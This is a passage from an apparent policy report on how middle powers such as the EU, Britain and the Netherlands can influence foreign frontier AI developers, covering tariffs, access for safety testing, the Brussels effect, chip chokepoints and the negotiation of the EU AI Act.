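Tariff threats have become harder to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Trump can still impose tariffs under other laws. One allows tariffs of up to 15%, but only for 150 days unless Congress approves an extension. Another, Section 301, has neither limit but requires an investigation first. An investigation into the AI Act would take months and would have to identify the offending rule, so European governments would have some warning and know what Washington wanted.

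US opposition to foreign limits on AI continued into the autumn. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* (October 2026) notes that Burnham's plan for global standards could cause friction because Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". But the measures that carried actual penalties concerned taxes, platforms and speech. A government therefore has good reason to expect American complaints about a strict frontier AI rule, but less reason to be sure that a penalty will follow.

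### Security ties

European countries rely on the United States for intelligence and, through NATO, for defence. Washington has shown it will interrupt security cooperation to gain leverage. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace negotiations.

Vance linked NATO to technology rules before he took office. In a September 2024 interview that touched on the EU's treatment of X, he suggested that American support for NATO should depend on Europe's respect for free speech. Washington seems very unlikely to give up an alliance over a testing requirement, because doing so would hurt its own bases and arms sales. But governments that fear Russia may still avoid a dispute that gives an American president another reason to question NATO.

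Smaller withdrawals are easier to carry out. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that British security officials feared this was the start of a trend, although AISI had received OpenAI's new model, Astra, before its release. In August the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the latest models.

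The following month, LBC reported, citing The Telegraph, that the White House had asked companies to withhold their models from the institute, then reversed course after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. No account mentions a demand for weaker British rules. The reversal is encouraging for London because persuasion worked this time, after failing in June. But the institute can test models only with their developers' consent, so it has no legal recourse if the developers' own government tells them to withhold their models.

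This may discourage Britain from legislating, but it could also encourage it, since the arrangement is worth less if a request by phone can end it. A legal duty to submit models for testing would at least give developers selling in Britain a reason to resist such a request.

### Developers' delays and refusals

Developers can withhold products without a government order. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The threat was not credible because competitors would gladly have served the EU's market of about 450 million people.

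Delaying a release costs companies less, and they have often done it. Google launched its chatbot Bard in most of the EU about two months after its wider release in 2023. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The licence for its Llama 3.2 multimodal models then excluded companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that other companies built with them. Apple postponed several AI features in the EU that year and blamed the Digital Markets Act.

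These companies were mostly complaining about privacy and competition law, so their delays are weak evidence of how they would react to a safety test for frontier models. Technical problems and limited computing power can also delay a launch, and a company that opposes regulation has an incentive to blame the regulator.

Comparing countries with similar laws helps a little to explain why launch dates differ. Britain kept most of the EU's data-protection rules after it left, yet Meta launched its AI assistant there in October 2024 and in the EU in March 2025. The wording of the law cannot explain most of that gap. Meta may have expected British regulators to enforce the rules more flexibly. If so, developers can press for lighter enforcement without asking parliament to change the law.

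Regulators sometimes win these disputes. Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after giving the regulator much of what it wanted: privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

### What China can offer and withhold

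China has less influence over European access to frontier models because Europeans rely less on Chinese ones. Chinese companies mainly offer open-weight models. Beijing could block new releases, but that would push users back towards American suppliers.

Open-weight models put pressure on regulators indirectly, through competition. The EU can fine an American developer with offices and customers in Europe. A Chinese developer may have neither, and copies of its model will circulate even if it ignores the AI Act. If the EU enforces the Act strictly against American companies alone, users could switch to Chinese models and be no safer. This pressure exists whether or not the Chinese government intends it.

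European countries have restricted some Chinese AI services with little visible punishment from China. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over privacy concerns. When Australia banned it from government devices a few days later, China's foreign ministry accused Canberra of politicising technology but did not announce a trade penalty.

Beijing also offers its own plans for international governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for respect for national sovereignty and a larger voice for developing countries, and criticises exclusive groups and technological monopolies. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wanted to base in Shanghai. China is seeking diplomatic support for these proposals, which do not require other governments to weaken their laws. They will probably appeal more to countries that want technology and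 training than to Germany or France, which already take part in the G7's discussions. A government that joins could still find it awkward to criticise Chinese developers later.

Export restrictions apply much more pressure. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced much broader controls that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for materials used to make advanced chips. After Trump met Xi Jinping that month, Beijing suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026. Europe was exposed to both the restrictions and a truce it did not negotiate.

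The Dutch government faced more targeted pressure. On 30 September 2025 it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared the company would move technology and production abroad. Days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned of shortages. China began allowing some shipments in November, and the Dutch minister then suspended his order.

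American officials had pressed the Dutch over Nexperia's Chinese management before the order, so the Netherlands came under pressure from both the United States and China. Nexperia makes simple chips, and the dispute had nothing to do with rules for AI models. But China's response was aimed at a particular government decision, and the Dutch could see how to end the pressure. In that respect, the response was closer to punishment for a policy than America's cut-off of Fable and Mythos was.

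### The US–China dialogue and everyone else

The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI. After another meeting in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese side also announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

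Other countries could benefit from cooperation between the United States and China without taking part. If an AI system attacked banks or power grids in both countries, a direct channel between the two governments might stop them from blaming each other. A shared testing standard could improve models everywhere, because the same few companies supply most customers. Better relations might also make Washington less likely to cut off allies' access to technology out of fear that it would reach China.

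But governments outside the talks may hear about an incident late, even if it affects their own hospitals or banks. They also have no say in what the two powers test or ignore. If Washington and Beijing settled on light rules, a stricter European law would face objections from both, and European officials could no longer hope to win the support of one against the other.

Nuclear diplomacy is a partial precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons won some changes, including an initial term of 25 years and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations. They had the most influence while the two powers still wanted their signatures. An AI agreement between the United States and China would not need European signatures, because the developers are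 already under American or Chinese law.

The talks also complicate Burnham's offer, reported by LBC, to make Britain an "honest broker" on standards for frontier AI. Two governments that talk directly have less need of a go-between, so Britain would have to offer something more, such as technical expertise or the support of countries outside the talks.

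## What gives middle powers leverage over foreign developers

Middle powers can withhold things that AI developers want. The most valuable is permission to sell to their citizens, companies and public bodies. A few middle powers control parts of the chip supply chain, and some hope to become testers that both the United States and China would trust.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to countries that had no say in them. A company that has to meet the EU standard in Europe may find it cheaper to meet it everywhere than to run two versions of its product. Bradford gives five conditions:

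- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them also satisfies other countries.
- Companies cannot escape by moving. A rule about a consumer product applies wherever the company is based, while a tax on capital may drive the capital abroad.
- The product is hard to divide, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

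The last condition is the most disputed for AI. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than data protection was. To comply with the EU's data-protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessment. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. He thinks the EU could influence those changes only if it specified them early enough.

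Marie Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety group, disagrees with the general argument. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, she argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice would follow it worldwide, because its safety measures all apply to the model and customising models for each market would cost too much.

An example with invented numbers shows when each of them would be right. A developer sells €10 billion a year worldwide, including €2 billion in the EU and €0.5 billion in Britain, and earns a 30% profit on sales. A new safety rule costs 2% of sales wherever the developer applies it.

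| Developer's choice | Cost if the EU sets the rule (€ million) | Cost if Britain sets the rule (€ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apply the rule worldwide | 200 | 200 |
| Make a separate version for €5 million | 45 | 15 |
| Make a separate version for €300 million | 340 | 310 |
| Leave the market | 600 | 150 |

If a separate version that complies with a rule costs €5 million, the developer makes one for either the EU or Britain, and the rule doesn't spread to other markets. If it costs €300 million, the developer applies the EU's rule worldwide, but would leave Britain if Britain alone imposed the same rule. A country with a small market therefore has much less leverage by itself.

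Developers can clearly vary paperwork by country easily, along with many of the filters they put around a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards for different customers, so a developer could presumably vary its safeguards by country. But a company can't limit its protection of a model's parameters against theft to Europe. If it has to test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it there, it also learns about the danger to everyone else, although it could still launch in America first. Iradukunda's argument is strongest for security, testing and changes made during training.

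In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had been getting it to produce sexualised images of real people. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. X then stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. That restriction applied to all users, but X blocked the generation of similar images only in countries where they were illegal. Middle powers could evidently make a developer change its product, though the changes were filters on a service, and the damage to X's reputation worldwide may also have prompted them.

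Bradford also describes a second kind of Brussels effect, in which other governments copy EU law. There is less evidence of this for AI. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had echoed the AI Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. This finding fits an early prediction in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Brussels effect would be limited. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that the AI Act is better understood as experimentalist governance, in which regulators set broad goals, learn from how others try to meet them and revise the rules. On that view, a developer that helps write the EU's methods may influence them as much as they influence the developer.

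### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included about two dozen companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were on it, as were Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied against strict duties two years earlier. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

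Meta still has to comply with the law, and the technology news site The Decoder notes that companies that haven't signed the code have to work out for themselves how to do so. The Commission also warned that these companies might receive more requests for information, because it would know less about what they were doing, so signing was a fairly easy way to avoid extra work.

Signing the EU's code of practice demanded especially little of developers in the first year, when the Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Several leading developers had also published safety frameworks before the code existed, and many had promised to do so at the Seoul summit in 2024. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one. The EU may therefore have had little to do with a developer's use of the same framework in Europe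 and America. Better evidence of a Brussels effect would be a demanding measure that a developer introduced for the code and then applied worldwide.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that the EU should use its influence over documents to make its reports so cheap and useful that companies want to submit them elsewhere. Each report would include a standard summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether it needed to repeat the evaluation.

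If five regulators each required a separate report costing €2 million, replacing them with a shared report costing €4 million would save the developer €6 million (invented figures). A shared report would spread better information without forcing any government to adopt the EU's limits on risk. Christoph wanted the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to publish the report's format before August 2026. But he notes that qualified evaluators are scarce and that countries with their own AI ambitions may prefer to develop local evaluators, even at a higher cost.

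Governments can also set conditions as customers. Brookings estimates that public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP. Frontier AI is a tiny part of that, but a ministry can ask for test results in a contract without waiting for a new law. A developer that wants government business has a reason to comply, though a ministry is less likely to insist if it badly needs the model.

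### The EU's enforcement powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

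The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model through the developer's online interface, or for access to its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict sales of a model in the EU, withdraw it or order a recall.

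The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide revenue, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. The higher amount applies, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with revenue above €500 million. The developer in the earlier example, with €10 billion in revenue, could be fined at most €300 million. It would lose €600 million in profit by leaving the EU, so a restriction on sales is the stronger threat.

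Blocking American models would also hurt European users. If the Commission blocks only one, users can switch to another. Blocking every leading American model at once would do much more damage. Competition between developers therefore gives the Commission more leverage over a single company than over the whole industry.

As of the end of November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used these powers to fine a developer of a general-purpose model or take a model off the market. It may have made requests that neither side disclosed. Four months is a short time for such a case, since the Commission took two years to investigate and fine X under the Digital Services Act.

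Even so, the threat is uncertain. In a September 2026 briefing, the law firm Slaughter and May wrote that many of the issues that matter most to model providers were still unclear. Iradukunda worries that the AI Office has too few resources and that developers may therefore end up leading the code's implementation. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expected the code's success to depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. Developers that expect light enforcement have little reason to do expensive work in advance.

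### Chips, components and electricity

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its machines contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and other materials for making chips.

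| Chokepoint | Who could use it | Main cost to that country | How quickly the target could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands | ASML's sales and customers' trust | Many years to replace the machines |
| Mirrors and lasers for EUV | Germany | Lost exports and a dispute with the Netherlands | Many years to replace the parts |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | One of its most valuable exports | A few years for Micron, an American rival, to expand |
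| Chipmaking chemicals | Japan | Lost sales, possibly for good | Months or years, depending on the chemical |
| Electricity and sites | France, Canada, Nordic and Gulf countries | Lost investment | Often months to choose another site |

The Netherlands already restricts exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, in line with American policy. Under pressure from Washington that began during the first Trump administration, it has not let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Using the same power against American developers would be much harder. Most of the machines go to chipmakers such as TSMC, so restrictions would first hurt companies in Taiwan and South Korea. Europe would also get fewer chips.

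The effect would be slow if the Dutch government blocked only sales of new ASML machines. A chip factory that had 100 machines and planned to add 20 in a year would end the year with 17% fewer than planned, but the original 100 would still work. Withholding spare parts and repairs would do damage sooner, but it would also give customers a strong reason never to rely on ASML again.

The cost would be large for the Netherlands. In 2024 ASML sold 44 EUV machines for €8.3 billion, more than a quarter of its revenue. The United States could also retaliate long before anyone built a replacement. ASML makes EUV light sources in San Diego, and Brookings notes that American export rules already reach some equipment made abroad with American technology. Washington could restrict chips and cloud services as well. It could do serious harm in a day, whereas the serious harm the Dutch could do would take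 several years. The directive on Fable and Mythos showed how quickly Washington can act.

Japan has tried this kind of pressure on a smaller scale. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies found other suppliers and developed some substitutes at home, and their factories kept running. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. An EUV machine is much harder to replace than a chemical, but the case shows that using a chokepoint gives customers a reason to find alternatives.

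Anton Leicht accepts that countries with these industries have real leverage, but he thinks they would be foolish to use it. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he calls using it "economically suicidal". In *The Awareness Gap*, he describes export controls on ASML's machines as an appealing "desperation move" for a country that AI has left behind. He is warning the United States that neglected allies may become dangerous, and also warning the allies against such a move.

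Brookings also opposes using these supplies to apply pressure. It would rather show how much each side depends on the other, so that Washington has a reason for restraint. This use of leverage is modest but probably more realistic. It is more likely to discourage another cut-off than to make OpenAI or Google adopt a safety rule.

Energy gives more countries something to offer. Leicht's main example is the United Arab Emirates, which had the money to buy chips and the electricity to run them. He credits it with getting the Trump administration to change its approach to chip exports, and calls this the only semi-public feat of serious AI geopolitics by a middle power. But the Emirates wanted chips, not safer models, and a government that also asks for safety tests makes its offer less attractive.

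A company can also build its data centre somewhere else if a host asks for too much. Once it has paid for the buildings and power connection, moving becomes expensive and the host can demand more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" when he studied foreign investment in mines and oilfields. A host that uses this advantage may get better terms on the first data centre, but the company may not build a second one there. Local permits are therefore more useful for conditions tied to the site, such as who can enter it or how much electricity it uses, than for rules about how a foreign company trains its models.

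### Brokers between rivals

Rivals may need a go-between if neither will let the other inspect its AI systems. Tran bases a theory of middle-power influence on this problem. Even with full access to a large model, inspectors may be unable to explain its outputs, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons for secrecy. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and records of testing. A country with skilled evaluators and a reputation for fairness could gain influence by providing these to both sides.

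Tran supports this with three cases. South Korea depends heavily on the United States and on China, which bought more than half of South Korea's chip exports in 2024. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, South Korea got waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there. Singapore works with competing powers on separate issues, and industry groups have used its 2019 AI governance framework as a template. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to give development a larger place in discussions of AI.

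The Korean case is evidence that a country with valuable factories can get exceptions from American rules. It is weaker evidence of brokerage, because South Korea was bargaining for its own companies. The exceptions were also fragile, since the United States announced in August 2025 that it would end them and later replaced them with annual licences. Singapore and India influenced language and procedures, which matter, but neither country certified a frontier model for two rivals that distrusted each other.

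Tran acknowledges that three selected cases are an initial exploration, not a full causal theory. The existing network of public AI evaluators does not fill the role she describes. Christoph lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Because China is not a member, the network can make testing more consistent among its members but can't serve as a neutral referee between Beijing and Washington.

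A Cold War precedent shows that even trusted middle powers can do little as brokers or inspectors unless both great powers want an agreement. In August 1986 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. Their plan was technically plausible because seismometers can detect underground explosions. The Soviet Union was receptive, but the Reagan administration did not want to stop testing and did not take up the offer.

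AI evaluators also need access to models before they can prove their worth. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to be a broker, but the White House reportedly asked American companies to stop giving it models. A US–China agreement could make such an institute valuable if both governments wanted an outside check. Until then, its expertise gives Britain a good chance of being consulted but little power over either side.

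### Leicht's case against steering development

Leicht doubts that middle powers should try to influence frontier development at all. The AI Act technically sets conditions for entering a market, but he argues that it regulates foreign development in practice if a developer can't afford to leave that market and has to change how it builds models to stay. He concedes that the code of practice is a very effective way to implement the act's safety rules, but doubts that the rules can be enforced once they become expensive. A developer could then ask the US government for help and use its own economic weight to avoid them.

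The following invented figures illustrate his point. Complying with a measure would cost a developer €200 million, while lobbying against it costs €10 million and has a 60% chance of success. If the lobbying fails, the developer has to comply and also pay a €50 million fine. The expected cost of resisting is

10 + 0.4 × (200 + 50) = €110 million,

so the developer resists. If the measure cost only €10 million, resisting would have an expected cost of €34 million and the developer would comply. The EU could therefore have an excellent record of compliance with cheap rules and still fail the first time it asked for something expensive.

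Leicht thinks the EU's data-protection law succeeded because officials worked out the details before politicians elsewhere paid much attention. Companies then built systems around the law, which made it hard to undo. AI is now too important to escape political attention in the same way. American politicians are watching for foreign rules that affect their companies, and European governments have to choose their disputes carefully. Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation either.

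He also questions whether success would be worth the effort. California already requires some of the same transparency, so the gain from the EU's version may be small. A government that uses its influence in Washington on global AI safety has less left for trade, defence or access to chips. Advocates who ask for this may lose the trust of officials who want to know what their own country will get. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import.

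Leicht thinks the proposals that might force a change make the problem worse. He discusses a paper by ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI safety company, in which middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to stop dangerous development. He praises the paper's honesty about what such a strategy would require, but objects that the threat would be hard to back down from and that each participating country could gain by abandoning the others and making its own deal with Washington.

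He would put the effort into defences that middle powers control. They could prepare for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, deal with lost jobs and tax revenue, and adopt useful systems more quickly. These measures would benefit voters at home even without American cooperation, but they would do little against a model that escaped human control.

The EU's record partly supports each side. The Commission published the code despite American opposition and fined X despite threats over the EU's platform laws, so it does not always retreat. But leading developers were already doing much of what the code contained, and the fine was small relative to Musk's wealth. Neither case shows what would happen if the Commission ordered a developer to delay a major model.

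### Replies to Leicht

Schwab and colleagues answer Leicht most directly. They accept that middle powers cannot regulate a model where its developer trains it or, acting alone, write treaties that bind the leading laboratories. But they argue that deployment rules can't simply replace development rules, and that earlier research had not examined the requirements of middle powers' laws closely enough to settle the dispute.

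The study's main practical suggestion is to link testing to enforcement. Eleven of the jurisdictions it covers have a body with a mandate to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. Another country could change its law to give its own evaluators that power, without waiting for a treaty. It could also send its incident records to the AI Office, an idea the study takes from Iradukunda, and so draw on powers it lacks. Kenya, for example, might find a problem that the Commission could order a developer to fix.

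This answers the claim that nothing useful can be done about developers outside a global agreement, but not Leicht's prediction that governments will give way when the stakes rise. Giving an evaluator legal powers makes enforcement possible, but ministers could still tell it to be cautious. If every country relies on the AI Office, American pressure on Brussels could weaken all of them at once.

Brookings gives regulation more credit than Leicht does, noting that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. But it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management" and wants middle powers to build more of their own AI, particularly for factories, hospitals and other critical systems. It expects Washington to respond with chip licences, tighter cloud contracts or pressure through security ties, so it recommends stockpiling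 chips and using software that can move between suppliers.

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) recommends that the EU work with other middle powers on a "credible countermodel" to the American and Chinese approaches. The EU would combine AI regulation with competition law and the Digital Markets Act, aiming for moderate state control and a larger number of strong companies. CERRE argues that a few powerful developers are easier for a regulator to watch but also better able to capture it. CERRE is a Brussels research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, and both companies supported or contributed to the project.

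That partly answers Leicht, because a developer with several good competitors has less power to resist Brussels. But CERRE's plan depends on enforcing the kind of platform rules that have already led to American threats. The plan could reduce Europe's dependence in the long run but could provoke more retaliation in the meantime. New European companies would also want light regulatory obligations for themselves, as Mistral does.

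Leicht allows that stronger middle powers could influence frontier development later, which is close to Brookings' position. Building that strength will take years. The EU's first large AI computing sites are not due to operate until about mid-2028, and Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans its main robotics model for around 2030. A government that waits for that capacity before regulating would have no say over the models developers release in the meantime.

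## France and Germany in the making and revision of the EU AI Act

The AI Act almost became law without binding duties for developers of frontier models. In November 2023, shortly before the last round of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct. By February 2024 all three had accepted a binding law. France and Germany asked for changes again in 2025, this time mainly to the rules for particular uses of AI.

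No foreign government is known to have threatened in 2023 to penalize France or Germany over the act. The dispute is therefore useful evidence of what the two governments wanted before the American pressure of 2025 and 2026.

### How the dispute began

The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI systems by intended purpose, so a program that screened job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. A model that could do both did not fit the scheme.

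The Council, whose chair rotates every six months, changed the act's treatment of general-purpose AI in stages, as Kohn and van Neerven recounted in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023). Slovenia, in the chair in late 2021, proposed exempting general-purpose AI until someone sold or used it for a purpose the act covered. In 2022 France proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that could be used in a high-risk system, and the Czech government then wanted to apply all the high-risk duties to it. In June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for every "foundation model", an earlier name for a general-purpose model, whatever its use.

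Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. On 24 October they seemed close to a compromise that set two levels of obligations. Under a Spanish draft of 5 November, every developer would document its model's abilities and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the act taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the definition in the act itself.

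At a Council working group on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding duties for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives left about two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said he would have put the talks' chance of success at "maybe 0% or 10%" at that point, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

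France and Germany objected to the heavier duties even though these would have applied mainly to American developers, which should have suited governments with smaller competitors at home. But nobody knew where the threshold would be set, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha both hoped to build larger models. Aleph Alpha had just announced about $500 million in funding, and its next model might have exceeded a threshold that its 2023 models did not.

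### What the three governments asked for and what they got

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint "non-paper", an informal document for negotiators, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (Italy, France and Germany, 2023). They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the act should regulate general-purpose systems that companies offer to users but leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation".

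The mandatory part was a "model card" for each model. It could include the number of parameters, the intended use, known limits, bias studies and security test results. A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and the authorities would publish suspected violations. No penalties would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, the EU could introduce penalties after an observation period and a study of what had gone wrong.

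On 19 November, the Commission proposed a compromise that kept two levels of duty, used training compute as the first measure of systemic risk and added codes of practice. The 8 December deal and the final act followed much of this design.

| Issue | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Codes of conduct, with a compulsory model card | Binding duties, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply |
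| Duties for every model | Information about abilities, limits and testing | Technical documents, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cyber security |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines, with enforcement starting a year after the duties |
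| Open-weight models | No specific exemption | Exemption from some documentation duties if the release is free and open source, unless the model has systemic risk |

France, Germany and Italy lost on the main points of their paper. The act gives codes a supporting role, contains the two-tier system the three had rejected and provides for fines. Macron still objected three days after the deal, calling it "not a good idea" and warning that Europe might regulate things it no longer produced or invented, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). He may also have wanted to reopen the text before the member states voted.

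Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, judged the same result a major victory for developers. It compared the deal with the Parliament's text of June 2023 and found that negotiators had deleted most of the binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. It also noted that GPT-4 was the only system above the compute threshold in March 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said it was fine.

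The three governments cannot take credit for the tiers, because the Parliament had already given up equal duties for all models by 24 October, two weeks before the walkout. They have a better claim to the softer wording that followed. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) attributes the open-source exceptions largely to their pressure and treats this as evidence that governments try to shape EU law in advance to reduce its later burden on them.

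The compute threshold also turned out to be less of a burden on small companies than critics feared. Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of Mistral, told a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence in May 2026 that the threshold was not a problem for Mistral, which had raised a lot of money, but would be one for small new developers (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run at the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Few very small companies can spend that much on one run, though O expects powerful models to become easier to train. He also said that developers above the threshold had to ask for authorisation, but the act requires them to notify the Commission, not to wait for its permission.

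### The German coalition and the vote of February 2024

The member states still had to approve the December deal. Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, but they needed a fourth government to block the law. Even so, given their combined weight, Table.Media's *AI Act: MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023) predicted no Council majority for binding duties while the three opposed them.

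By late January 2024, Austria and Slovakia also had reservations. Austria was worried about data protection and police use of biometric identification, and Slovakia wanted clearer definitions, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*. The five countries together had about half of the EU's population. Without Germany, they had about 32%, slightly below the 35% needed to block the act.

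Germany's governing coalition was divided over the compromise. Chancellor Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) resisted it through their digital minister, Volker Wissing. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the Chancellery had to intervene. Bertuzzi's *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act* (2024) describes Wissing as isolated within the coalition and forced to drop his reservations. Germany's resulting support for the compromise shifted the balance against France.

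Germany's governing parties disagreed about more than foundation models. Brussels Signal's *Germany endorses AI Act but not all think it's so smart* (2024) reports that the FDP had blocked approval on civil liberties grounds. Wissing's ministry also asked the Commission to clarify that the act did not apply to AI in medical devices. Party labels are misleading, because Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister, had called for "innovation-friendly" rules on general-purpose AI in October. His party later backed the binding compromise, so the coalition split explains Germany's eventual concession better than its original objection.

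France kept trying to change the text for longer than Germany did. Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* reports that France led the late attempts. Its government's final request was for an assurance that the act would not hold back French AI companies or give them too many obligations. Once Germany had changed sides, a French vote against the act would have had little chance of stopping it. All 27 governments voted in favour on 2 February.

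Governments usually give up their less important demands first, so the final requests suggest what each side's priorities were. France's concerned its AI companies, while the German digital ministry's concerned a product that uses AI. But the ministry may not have spoken for the whole German government, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that both countries had recently argued for relaxing the rules on the most powerful models.

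### How much did Mistral and Aleph Alpha influence their governments?

Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees when it became a major participant in the debate. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded. Macron also invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI company, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote in a post afterwards that he had said something one week and the head of state had announced a measure based on it the next. The post as quoted does not mention the AI Act, and the announcement could have been about something else, such as funding.

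Aleph Alpha had similar access in Berlin. It had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Scholz, Habeck and Wissing. Andrulis also attended a cabinet retreat in August. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating the use of models but not the models themselves, and the German government adopted the same argument.

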